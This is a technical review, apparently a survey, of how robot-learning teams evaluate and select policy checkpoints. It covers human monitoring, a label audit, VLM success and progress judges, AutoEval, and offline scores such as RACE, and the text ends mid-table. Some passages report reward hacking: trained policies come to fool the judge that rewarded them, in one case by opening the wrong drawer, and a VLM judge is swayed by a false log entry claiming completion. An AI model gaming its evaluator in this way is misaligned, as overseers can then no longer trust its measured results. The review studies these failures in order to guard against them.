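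These results suggest that a person monitoring training doesn't need to watch the robot constantly, provided they look at the right moments. The end of each rollout is predictable, so they can plan to watch it. But a collision or a brief pull on the wrong drawer can happen at any time, and someone who looks up only for the final frame will miss it. Recording every rollout lets a person label these events later, but it doesn't prevent the unsafe ones.

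### Trusting a policy because it usually works

People also check reliable machines less carefully. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes *complacency* as missing more of an automated system's failures when the system is more reliable. The cause may be misplaced trust more than boredom, since *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

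Much of this research comes from aviation, where the machines are far more reliable than a robot in training. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses operators who trust systems that fail once in ten million hours. Someone monitoring a policy that fails once in ten rollouts is reminded to pay attention much more often.

But a policy usually fails less often as training goes on, so the monitor is likely to be least careful with the latest checkpoints. Suppose the true success rate falls from 80% to 70% late in a run, and the monitor recognises every success. If the monitor mistook 5% of failures for successes before the fall and 37% after it, the recorded success rate would stay at about 81%.

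An experiment with software agents suggests that people's attention can drop sharply after a success. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw agents whose work sometimes contained a defect that caused no visible error. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. They were often highly confident after missing a defect, so asking monitors how sure they are is a poor check. The samples are small, and inspecting an agent's work is different from watching a robot arm move, but people monitoring robots also see many successes between failures.

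Short shifts are the usual remedy, but the evidence for them is indirect. If most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, cutting a shift from two hours to one won't help much. Two people could instead swap every 15 minutes, with one watching the robot while the other resets objects or labels recordings. Swapping this often is sensible, but the studies above don't test whether it produces better labels.

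A colleague can measure the problem by adding twenty recordings of known failures to each batch of videos without telling the monitor which they are. If the monitor catches 19 in the first batch and 13 in the last, the later labels need checking again. Complacency is also a reason to hide a success classifier's output until the monitor has labelled the rollout. Both measures take little effort, but there is no direct evidence from robot training that either works.

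### How many robots one person can supervise

Training several robots at once collects data faster but divides the monitor's attention. There is no general number of robots that one person can handle. In the drone experiment, each participant monitored four vehicles, according to MIT News, but they needed help only a few times an hour. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) studied where people look when they watch two robots through six camera views. It found that viewing patterns varied between people, and left larger groups of robots to future work.

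The task limits how many robots one person can monitor. On Cowling's arm, a rollout lasted up to 30 seconds and the operator then took 20 seconds to put the balls back. An operator who also watches the last ten seconds of each rollout spends 30 of every 50 seconds on one robot, which leaves too little time for a second. If a script did the resets, each robot would need only ten seconds of the operator's time per cycle, and one person could in theory label the results of five.

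Takeovers lower that limit. Suppose each robot needs a person's help 10% of the time, independently of the others. While the monitor is helping one of two robots, the other has a 10% chance of needing help at any moment. With four robots, the chance that at least one of the other three needs help is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Adding robots is therefore reasonable only if they can wait safely, for example by pausing automatically when nobody responds. A person can safely monitor only one robot if it could injure someone or break something within a second.

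### An audit of 1,340 labels

Even an attentive person with a good view makes mistakes, and Cowling measured how many. One operator labelled 1,340 rollouts over 17 days, marking each a success or failure as it happened. After testing ended, Cowling compared every label with the camera and joint recordings to check whether the arm had moved, whether the ball had been between the jaws, and whether the ball was still on the table at the end.

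The operator got 27 labels wrong (2.0%). They recorded 16 of 877 real failures as successes (1.8%) and 6 of 463 real successes as failures (1.3%), and gave five failures the wrong type. The overall error rate is close to the 2.31% from the recheck of the large-behaviour-model trials.

Ten of the 27 errors were data-entry mistakes rather than errors of judgement. The operator had entered results one row off or swapped two neighbouring rows, which left the total for each block of rollouts unchanged. In six others, the operator had recorded a success although the ball was still in the gripper when time ran out, which the written criterion clearly counted as a failure.

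The 2% figure comes from a task that is easy to judge, with one ball and one basket. It also counts only errors that the recordings could reveal. A task such as folding a towel neatly would probably produce more disagreement, and an audit based on joint positions wouldn't settle it.

The audit is the best-tested remedy, and it took little human time. Simple rules settled most cases (an arm that never moved can't have succeeded, for example), and the operator rewatched only twelve doubtful rollouts. Correcting the labels lowered the total only slightly, from 473 successes to 463, but it changed some individual results by one or two successes. Wrong labels can also affect later work that reuses them. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) used the corrected labels for 930 of these rollouts to test a way of choosing policies.

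### Favourites and shifting standards

The operator also knew which policy was running. The audit can't show whether this affected the labels, but it can when some outcomes are borderline. Suppose 10 of every 50 rollouts could reasonably be labelled either success or failure, and the operator passes seven of them for the checkpoint they expect to win and three for the other. That alone gives the first checkpoint a lead of eight percentage points in success rate.

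The remedy is to hide each checkpoint's identity from the person labelling it. A colleague can give the checkpoints random names and keep the key until all the labels are final. Cowling lists the lack of blinding as a limitation and plans an automated test bench that would score rollouts without access to the identity of the policy that produced them. The audited study therefore supports the reason for blinding, but doesn't measure how much blinding helps. Even with random names, someone who has watched a run for hours may recognise a checkpoint by how it approaches the ball.

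A person's standards can also drift even when they have no favourite checkpoint. Someone who has just watched fifty clumsy attempts may accept a result that they would have rejected that morning. If the team tests old checkpoints in the morning and new ones in the afternoon, the new ones may be judged more leniently. Mixing the order spreads the drift across all of them. Cowling shuffled the test blocks for one of the four types of policy so that the time of day would not favour particular models. To measure drift directly, the same person can label a fixed set of twenty borderline videos at the start and end of the project.

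People who supply training feedback are inconsistent too. Christiano and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. This implies an error rate of at least 5%, since half of the random answers would be wrong. In one of their runs, a simulated hopping robot made irregular progress because a single contractor hadn't kept to the usual labelling schedule.

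Double labelling catches many of these errors. If two people each get 2% of labels wrong, independently of each other, they will make the same mistake on only 0.04% of rollouts and disagree on about 4%, which a third person then has to review. The recheck of the large-behaviour-model trials did find errors.

The calculation fails if both people watch the same misleading video. A hand that hides the object from the only camera will fool them both, and their agreement will make the label look more certain than it is. It is better to give the second person a different view, or to have someone at the robot check the object by hand while a colleague who doesn't know the checkpoint labels the video.

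## Automatic judges of robot videos

Labelling every rollout twice, from two camera views, soon uses up a team's time. A learned judge can score every video at any hour, though it makes its own errors.

Some judges are success classifiers, like the one in HIL-SERL, which output yes or no. Others are *progress models*, which output a number for how far the task has progressed, often at every moment of the video. Developers of both usually start from a vision-language model (VLM), a network pretrained on images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots.

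### From camera frames to a score

*AutoEval* uses a simple classifier to label each rollout as a success or failure. An operator steers the robot into finished and unfinished states and saves about 1,000 camera images, which takes less than ten minutes. The team then trains PaliGemma, an open VLM, on these images to answer a question such as "Is the drawer open? Answer yes or no". When a rollout ends, the classifier sees only the last image, so a robot that knocks over a cup before opening the drawer is still labeled a success.

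Robometer, the progress model that CriticHack tested, uses more of the video:

1. The system takes eight frames from the rollout so far, always including the first and the current one, and puts the written instruction in front of them.
2. It inserts a marker after each frame. The network reads the sequence in order, so its output at the fifth marker depends on the instruction and the first five frames only.
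3. At each marker, a small network gives a probability to each of ten levels of progress between 0 and 1. The progress score is the average level, weighted by those probabilities.
4. Another small network gives the probability that the task is complete at that frame.

Liang and colleagues trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including expert demonstrations, videos of people, simulations and failed attempts. For a successful demonstration with T frames, the progress label at frame t is t/T. A failed attempt has no such label because nobody can say what percentage of the task remains after, for example, a robot drops a cup halfway to the shelf.

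They therefore added a comparison objective. The model receives two videos and one instruction, and predicts which video shows the task done better. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct video, so it is far larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. Some pairs match a success with a failure at the same task. Others show two different tasks, and the correct video is the one that fits the instruction. The rest match a demonstration with a copy that runs partly backwards, which imitates a robot undoing its own work.

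To find out what the comparisons and failures contributed, Liang and colleagues trained versions without them. They tested each version on recordings from three institutions not represented in the training data.

| Training | Correlation of score with time in successful videos | Ordering of failed, partial and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
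| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The last column is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, 0.64 means that 82% of pairs were in the right order. The middle column hardly changes while the last one doubles. A judge that ignored the video and reported only the elapsed time would score a perfect 1 in the middle column, so a team choosing a judge should look at how it orders failures and successes instead.

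Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a judge that gives one score to a whole rollout. It receives the video and the task, and returns a whole number on this scale:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements not met |
| 4 | One minor requirement not met |
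| 5 | All requirements met |

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* reproduces the prompt used to train this judge, which limits the judgement to the final state. Like AutoEval's classifier, the judge is therefore unreliable for detecting collisions and other mishaps along the way.

Most public robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues had to create artificial failures. For example, they kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but changed the instruction to putting the pepper on a shelf or cleaning the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale, but on rollouts from real policies the error was about 0.80 with or without them. The artificial failures trained the model to use the instruction across many robots, but did little to make its scores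 more accurate on the natural failures in the test.

### A reward can help training without measuring progress

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of the field, that a policy's improvement when trained on a judge's scores doesn't prove that the scores are right. A reward may improve a policy without faithfully representing progress, and an accurate progress estimate may still be too sparse or noisy to train on.

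The mathematics of one common training method shows how this can happen. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, added a progress model's output to an ordinary reward for completing the task. If p_t is the estimated progress at step t, the robot receives at each step

task reward + γp_{t+1} − p_t

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ignoring γ, the added terms over a whole rollout are (p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_T − p_{T−1}). Everything cancels except p_T − p_0. Nie and colleagues set p to zero at the end, so the total is −p_0, which is the same for every rollout from the same start.

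In theory, wrong progress scores can speed up or slow down learning, but the task reward alone determines which policy is best. After 30 minutes of training on real insertion tasks, the method had an average success rate of 60.0%, compared with 37.8% when Robometer supplied the progress scores. That is good evidence that the scores are useful for training, but it doesn't show that a rollout with a final score of 0.8 is better than one with 0.7.

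Usefulness and accuracy do often go together. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on it. They also trained a real arm on two tasks with different sources of reward:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
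| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap between the person and RoboReward on the monkey task is 15 successes to 10. RoboReward was clearly good enough to learn from. But selecting a checkpoint requires the judge to rank rollouts from different policies correctly and recognise a real success.

### How often judges agree with people

A learning policy's failures are harder to judge than expert demonstrations. Lee and colleagues compared 22 models on videos from successful demonstrations, including the relabelled and shortened copies, and on videos from RoboArena, a collection of real policy rollouts that people had scored. The table gives the average error in points on the five-point scale.

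| Judge | Demonstrations and edited copies | Policy rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.83 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Four of these five did worse on the policy rollouts. One likely reason is that a judge trained on demonstrations has few examples of a robot losing progress. Nie and colleagues note that a model trained with elapsed time as its label may predict rising progress while the robot is stuck or undoing its work.

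RoboReward-8B came first of the 22, but did much less well in an independent test. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, and three quarters of the failures happened naturally. It measures *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge gets right, so guessing scores 0.5. RoboReward-8B scored 0.62, while the best of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. All five models built specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general-purpose models they started from. Newer general-purpose models may do better, but a judge's rank on its developers' own benchmark is a weak guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

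The judges' performance depended more on the visual evidence needed to tell whether the robot had succeeded than on the robot or the type of task. The judges were fairly reliable when an object visibly moved to the right place, but no model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks in which success depends on contact. A peg that stops just short of its hole looks almost the same as one that is fully in. Cropping the video to the part that shows the outcome raised the best model's score by about two percentage points, a worthwhile but small improvement.

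Navasardyan and colleagues also found that judges tend to report success when the evidence is ambiguous. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on generating robot videos, found the opposite bias in GPT-5. On 100 real clips, half of them successes, GPT-5's verdicts matched people's on 78. It correctly identified 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes. A team therefore can't assume which way a judge will err, and has to measure the judge's errors on the team's own robot.

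Errors of this size make checkpoints harder to tell apart. By the same formula as for human labelling errors, GPT-5's error rates would turn one policy's true success rate of 80% into a recorded 55%, and another's 40% into 32%. The better policy still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 22. Separating the two with the same confidence would take nearly four times as many rollouts as with perfect labels.

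The text that accompanies a video can also change the result. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes judges that give different rewards for the same behaviour when the instruction is reworded. In an example from *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026), a robot had to pass a pen from its left arm to its right, but the right arm never took it. A Qwen model correctly judged from the images that the robot was losing progress, but changed its answer when it also received a false log entry reporting completion. A team should use the same wording of each instruction for every checkpoint it compares, and give the judge the video without the robot's own reports.

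### AutoEval: testing policies overnight

A judge removes the labelling but not the resetting. AutoEval automates both, so that a robot arm can test policies with nobody in the room. Each trial runs as follows:

1. The policy under test runs for a set number of steps.
2. The success classifier labels the final image.
3. A separate *reset policy* puts the objects back. The team trains it on about 100 demonstrations, which take less than two hours to collect.
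4. A classifier for resets checks the scene, and the reset policy tries again if necessary.
5. If repeated attempts fail, or a motor won't restart, the system sends a message to a person on call.

Software also keeps the arm inside a fixed workspace, so that a poor policy can't easily damage the equipment.

AutoEval's developers compared it with human-run evaluations, using six policies and five tasks that involved a drawer, a toy eggplant and a cloth. Each policy had 50 rollouts per task under each method. The two methods' success rates had an average correlation of 0.942. Two methods can rank some policies differently even when their success rates correlate strongly, so the developers also found, for each policy, the largest gap in success rate between it and any policy whose rank relative to it differed between the two methods. These gaps averaged 1.5 percentage points, which is very low.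 This measure is close to selection regret.

In a 24-hour test, AutoEval ran about 850 rollouts and needed human help three times. That would be enough to test 17 checkpoints with 50 rollouts each. Its developers estimate that it saves more than 99% of an evaluator's time, assuming each request for help takes a minute. But if nobody answers a request at night, the robot may stand idle for hours.

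Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work, and some work remains after that. A close check of 50 trials found three false successes after failed resets. If the eggplant is still in the sink when a trial starts, the final image may show a success that the policy didn't earn, so someone should check the first image of each trial as well as the last. Scores also began to fall after about eight hours because the cheap motors overheated. The developers now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours. A team comparing checkpoints should also alternate between them so that one checkpoint doesn't get all the trials with hot motors. The classifier gives only a yes or no, so finding out how a policy fails still means watching the videos.

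The agreement with people is the strongest evidence for automatic judging, but it has limits. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that the comparison tests the whole system and doesn't isolate the classifier's accuracy. The six policies came from different projects and differed widely, whereas neighbouring checkpoints from one run may differ by only a few points. None of the six had trained against AutoEval's classifier.

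### A judge that trained the policy cannot certify it

A judge that supplied the training reward should not also decide whether the resulting checkpoint works. Training pushes the policy toward behaviour that the judge scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake.

Suppose 20% of a policy's attempts initially succeed, 10% fail but are accepted by the judge as successes, and 70% fail and are rejected. The judge gives accepted attempts a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0. Under the KL-penalty formula used to test the learned reward before training, the probabilities of outcomes with the same reward change by the same factor. Real and false successes therefore stay in a 2:1 ratio as they replace the rejected failures.

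| | Before training | After strong training | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Failures the judge accepts | 10% | 30% | 33% |
| Failures the judge rejects | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Success rate according to the judge | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| Share of failures the judge accepts | 12.5% | 75% | 100% |

The judge has not changed, but it now accepts every failure instead of one in eight. Its accuracy on the starting policy therefore does not predict its accuracy on the final one. The real outcome could be even worse, because the policy can also learn new ways to fool the judge during training.

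On the drawer task in *CriticHack*, the success test in Robometer's published training recipe accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. An engineer who used that test to choose a checkpoint could pick one that opens the wrong drawer.

The rule also covers a judge that decided when training rollouts should end, since the policy can learn to trigger that decision. Picking the best of many checkpoints with a separate judge is also a search, though a much smaller one, so the selected checkpoint still needs new rollouts and human labels before anyone reports its success rate.

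### When a second judge shares the same errors

One remedy is to train with one judge and select checkpoints with another. This helps only if the judges make different mistakes, as with two people labelling the same video. Two judges that each accept 20% of failures would both accept only 4% if their errors were independent, but could both accept the full 20% if they made the same errors.

Robometer and RoboReward are a poor pair in this respect. Both started from versions of Qwen3-VL and were trained on the Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena collections. They also reward similar mistakes. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave top marks when a robot picked up the wrong object, and presented Robometer as more reliable. But on the drawer task, training with rewards from either one increased wrong-object failures.

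High agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) used three VLMs to rate robot rollouts and kept the two that agreed most, measured by Cohen's kappa. They agreed well on simple tasks but less well on tasks involving stacking, contact or soft objects. This selection reduces random noise, but it may also favour judges that make the same mistakes. The paper also used a separate success classifier as a check.

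A team can test whether two judges share errors by running both on failures that people have confirmed. If each judge wrongly accepts 20 out of 100 failures, both would accept about four of the same ones if their errors were independent. If both accept 15 of the same ones, the judges mostly miss the same failures. The failures should come from the trained policy, because a shared mistake that was rare at the start may have become common through training.

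The best second judge uses different evidence from the first. A sensor on the drawer measures how far it has opened, regardless of how the video looks. A classifier trained on images of this particular cabinet, including some with the wrong drawer open, is also better than another general-purpose model with the same camera view. For insertion tasks, where every model in FailBench scored close to chance, a force reading or a person checking by hand is more sensible than a second VLM.

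### Dividing the work between judges and people

One practical arrangement is to have automatic judges screen every rollout and people label a random sample, plus every rollout on which the judges disagree. Nie and colleagues used a more thorough version to annotate training data. GPT-5.6 Sol marked where robots stalled or lost progress, and people annotated the same recordings without seeing its answers. The model and the people chose the same main category for 87.56% of 8,146 RoboArena recordings. A third party reviewed the disagreements, and independent reviewers checked samples of the agreements, which can reveal mistakes that the model and the person both made.

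A robotics team can save time by having people label only some of the rollouts:

1. **Choose the judges before training.** Keep at least one away from the training reward, and test it on about 100 labelled rollouts that include each failure on the team's list.
2. **Screen every rollout.** Let each judge return "unclear" as well as success or failure, and count "unclear" as a disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' survey warns that a model which always returns a confident score can be unsafe even if its average error is low.
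3. **Label the disagreements and a random sample of the rest.** The people labelling should not see the judges' answers or the checkpoint's name.
4. **Combine the labels by group.** Disagreements are unusual cases, so a simple average of all the labels would be misleading.

Suppose that a robot runs one checkpoint 200 times overnight, with these results:

| Judges' answers | Rollouts | Labelled by people | Successes found | Estimated successes |
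|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both success | 120 | 30 | 27 | 108 |
| Both failure | 50 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Disagreement | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |

The estimate is 128 successes out of 200, or 64%. It takes 70 labels and is about as precise as an estimate from labeling 95 randomly chosen rollouts. The saving is modest because the judges are fairly often wrong about the same rollout. With more accurate judges, 70 labels would give a more precise estimate.

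The random sample has to cover every checkpoint being compared. If people find that a judge accepts more failures from one checkpoint than from another, the team should compare the checkpoints using the people's labels instead of the judge's success rates. The team can also use those labels to improve the training reward, but it then needs new labels to evaluate the next policy.

People also have to define what the judges look for. *FLORA* (2026) describes a judge that scores each step of a task separately, using a written rubric with two to five levels per step. Step scores can show whether a policy fails at grasping or at placing, which a single yes-or-no score can't. But that judge learned from grades people supplied. In *CLIFT* (2026), Chen, Srikanth and colleagues needed less human work for a humanoid robot. They found that unadjusted VLM scores favoured superficial progress and missed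 failures of execution, so they asked people to compare 100 pairs of rollouts and kept the VLM scores that best matched those preferences. They then used those scores as a training reward, so by the independence rule the same scores couldn't be used to certify the final policy.

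## Shortlisting checkpoints with recorded demonstrations

A judge can score a rollout only after the robot has carried it out. Even at AutoEval's 850 rollouts a day, testing 100 checkpoints 50 times each would take nearly six days. A team can first narrow down the checkpoints using recordings of successful attempts at the task, usually made by a person steering the robot.

To score a checkpoint, a program feeds the policy the camera images and joint angles from one moment of a recording, then compares the policy's predicted action with what the demonstrator did next. Many policies predict a *chunk*, a short sequence of actions. The robot doesn't move, and the next moment comes from the recording, whatever the policy predicted. The team reuses the same recordings for every checkpoint. In Cowling's study of validation loss, scoring took about three minutes for a small policy and up to an hour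 for the largest.

Most of the evidence for this approach comes from imitation learning, where it should work best because the score measures how well a policy copies demonstrations.

### Validation loss and its record

The simplest score is validation loss, and the usual rule is to take the checkpoint where it is lowest.

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), usually called robomimic, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues tested this rule in simulation. They ran each evaluated checkpoint 50 times and compared the best one with the one that had the lowest validation loss. The lowest-loss checkpoint's success rate was between 10% and 100% lower, in relative terms. When the task was fitting a square nut onto a rod, the best checkpoint succeeded 80.7% of the time and the lowest-loss checkpoint 2.7%. When it was moving a hammer with two arms, the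 figures were 64.0% and 0.7%.

Those two results come from runs that held back 30% of the demonstrations for validation instead of the usual 10%, so a shortage of validation data doesn't explain them. Validation loss was lowest between epochs 100 and 300 of a 2,000-epoch run (an epoch here is 100 training updates), but the success rate kept rising long afterwards.

Some of the smaller gaps may be luck, because the highest scorer's success rate tends to be an overestimate. But the gap between 2.7% and 80.7% is too large to be luck.

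Mandlekar and colleagues tested only final checkpoints on a real arm, because real trials take a long time. Their results on choosing checkpoints therefore all come from simulation, although Cowling's paper describes them as results "on the robot".

Zhou, Dean and colleagues (2023) got a more favourable result in a small hardware test. In *Train Offline, Test Online*, they ran four checkpoints of an imitation policy on a Franka arm and weighed the material each one transferred. Checkpoints with lower error on 100 held-out demonstrations transferred more material, and an overtrained checkpoint did worse on both measures. Four checkpoints are weak evidence, and the paper recommends using this error only as a sanity check.

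A larger comparison on hardware had the opposite result. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) compared 67 offline measures with the success of about 200 checkpoints at picking up and inserting an object, and concluded that validation loss does not rank checkpoints by success. The analysis corrected for the number of measures. Without this correction, about three of 67 useless measures would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

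### A low-cost arm and 930 rollouts

Cowling examined why held-out error can mislead. The study trained four kinds of policy, each on 12 to 200 demonstrations of putting a ball in a basket, and repeated the training with different random seeds. The policies were ACT, which predicts actions directly; Diffusion Policy; and two pretrained vision-language-action models, SmolVLA and π0.5. Cowling then compared 82 checkpoints' scores on 25 held-out demonstrations with their results in 930 real rollouts, using the audited labels.

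The main score was *action error*, the average absolute difference between the predicted and recorded joint commands. Lower error should go with higher success, so a useful score correlates negatively with success.

| Policy | Correlation of error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among policies trained on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
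| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The correlation of −0.88 for ACT could be due entirely to the number of demonstrations, which an engineer already knows for each policy. More demonstrations both lower the error and raise success, so the two would correlate even if the error carried no other information. When Cowling simulated success rates that depended only on the number of demonstrations, the correlation was −0.89. None of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant.

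Action error was also misleading for comparing different kinds of policy. Among those trained on 200 demonstrations, policies with higher error tended to succeed more often (correlation +0.90). Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. The comparison is not quite fair, because errors are larger for steps further into the future, and Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps but Diffusion Policy over 24. Even so, SmolVLA and π0.5 were both scored over 50 steps and had nearly equal errors, but SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%.

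The main cause was the arm never leaving its resting position, which happened in 96% of rollouts for Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings and 47% for SmolVLA. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. They may even make it harder to detect, since many recordings began with the arm idle and a policy that stays still predicts those frames correctly. When Cowling cut the idle openings from the training data, Diffusion Policy went from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, although its validation scores got slightly worse.

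The error was much more informative among rollouts in which the arm started moving. For SmolVLA, its correlation with success in those rollouts was −0.81. A team could therefore test separately whether a policy will start the arm. Cowling suggests showing the policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations, with the arm at rest, and checking whether the predicted actions would move the arm within a second. This test needs no robot time, but nobody has yet compared its results with real starts in Cowling's data.

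The study covers one task on one arm, in dimmer light than the demonstrations were recorded in. Most policies had only ten rollouts, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points, so small differences between seeds would be hard to detect with any score. The study is good evidence against using held-out error to choose between training runs, but it doesn't test choosing a checkpoint within one run, because every policy tested on the robot was the final checkpoint of its run.

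Loss and action error can disagree within a run. Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5 produce an action by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in steps. Their loss measures how well the network removes noise at every noise level, whereas action error measures the error in the finished action. Cowling scored 700 intermediate checkpoints from ACT, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA runs. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the average held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, whatever the number of demonstrations, and then rose two- to fivefold, while action error fell by up to 29%. Choosing by loss would have selected a checkpoint only a tenth of the way through training. For such policies, a team should score the finished action instead of the loss.

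### Scoring only the decisive moments

The average error over a whole recording gives every moment equal weight. A robot carrying a bottle across a table can take many paths, so it may differ a lot from the demonstration without harm, but an error of a few millimetres as the gripper closes on the bottle's neck can ruin the attempt. The carrying takes up more of the recording and produces larger errors, so it accounts for most of the average.

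*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores checkpoints only on the decisive moments in held-out recordings. MSE, or mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences between predicted and recorded actions. A vision-language model marks the stretches where the robot handles an object, needs precision near a target, or does something visibly difficult or risky. The score is the median of the errors from those stretches.

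The score also makes two smaller corrections. It averages overlapping predictions before measuring the error, because robots often do this to move smoothly. It also allows the predicted actions to come slightly earlier or later than the recorded ones, because closing the gripper a fraction of a second late may do no harm.

Across 27 simulated policies, Critical Interval MSE had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary squared error. The policy with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best policy, which had the lowest Critical Interval MSE. Most of the improvement came from selecting the moments, as adding that step alone to ordinary error changed the correlation to −0.78.

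However, these 27 policies differed in design, size and training data as well as in length of training. Only one group of five was a series of checkpoints, saved every 20,000 steps, and ordinary squared error already ranked those five perfectly. The biggest improvement was for policies trained on different amounts of data, where ordinary error had a correlation of +0.90 and Critical Interval MSE had one of −0.70. The result is promising for comparing different policies, but it doesn't show that Critical Interval MSE is better than ordinary error for choosing checkpoints within one run.

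Tests on a Franka arm also showed that it matters who records the demonstrations. Huang and colleagues ran eight comparisons, each ranking four policies. The score gave exactly the right order in three of the four comparisons where the same people had recorded the training and validation data. When different people had recorded the validation data, the order was exactly right in only one of four, and in another the correlation had the wrong sign. A random order of four policies would be right only once in 24 tries on average, so the successes are unlikely to be chance. Given the difference between the two groups, a team should have its training operators record the held-out demonstrations too.

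### RACE: making early mistakes count for more

Critical Interval MSE needs a model to mark the important moments, whereas RACE, by Kim and colleagues, estimates from the recordings how much precision each moment requires. RACE also addresses a second fault of validation loss, which counts predictions in full even for situations the policy would never reach, such as the steps after it would have dropped the cup.

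For each checkpoint, RACE works as follows:

1. **Measure the deviation.** Split the action into groups with the same units, such as the gripper's movement and its rotation. For each group, measure the distance δ between the predicted and recorded actions. For a chunk, average only the larger half of the distances, so that a brief mistake still counts.
2. **Set the threshold.** Find the k recorded moments most similar to this one and measure how much their actions differ from each other. The threshold η is a chosen quantile of those differences. It is tight where successful recordings agree, as when the robot lowers a lid onto a box, and loose where they vary.
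3. **Penalise the excess.** Each group gets the score

   w = exp(−max(δ/η − 1, 0)).

   Any deviation within the threshold scores 1, so copying the recording even more closely earns nothing.
4. **Combine the groups.** The score for the time step is

   p = −log(average of exp(−w) over the groups).

   With one group, p = w. If two groups score 1 and 0.37, p is 0.63, a little below their average of 0.68.
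5. **Multiply through time.** Starting from C₀ = 1, compute C_t = C_{t−1} × p_t. One low score reduces every later value.
6. **Average.** With T time steps, the score for one recording is

   (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T) / T.

   The checkpoint's score is the average over all recordings.

For example, in a ten-step recording with one action group, a policy might stay within the threshold at every step but one, where it deviates by twice the threshold. That step scores exp(−1), or about 0.37.

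| | Running product | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake at step 3 | 1 for two steps, then 0.37 for eight | 0.49 |
| Mistake at step 9 | 1 for eight steps, then 0.37 for two | 0.87 |

The step scores average 0.94 in both cases. RACE scores the case with the early mistake much lower because that mistake puts more of the recording in doubt.

The running product can also penalize small excesses too heavily over long runs. A policy that exceeds the threshold by 10% at every step scores 0.60 over ten steps, but only about 0.03 over 300. The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of threshold. On four simulated tasks, RACE's rank correlation with success was 0.76. It fell to 0.31 with the loosest possible threshold and to 0.42 with a constant threshold. Replacing the running product with a simple average reduced the correlation to 0.63, so the thresholds contributed more than the product.

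Kim and colleagues also checked whether RACE can distinguish harmless errors from serious ones. They added noise to a trained policy in two ways that changed its average error by the same 2.5%. Light noise throughout lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and the RACE score by 1.4%. Heavier noise, added only while the robot aligned a lid with its box, lowered the success rate by 40 points and the RACE score by 53%.

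### How well RACE ranks checkpoints

The main simulated test closely resembles choosing a checkpoint in practice. Kim and colleagues trained imitation policies on eight two-armed tasks, with ten runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. They scored each checkpoint on only ten held-out demonstrations and measured its success over 200 rollouts.

They compared RACE with validation loss and with the *off-manifold norm*, which they credit to Pan and colleagues. This score measures only the part of the predicted action that no weighted sum of the actions recorded at similar moments could produce. If those recorded actions move the gripper across a table in various directions, a predicted movement in any direction across the table has no error, but a downward movement does. A possible weakness is that the weights can be negative or any size, so moving backwards or ten times too far also has no error.

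| | RACE | Validation loss | Off-manifold norm | Random order |
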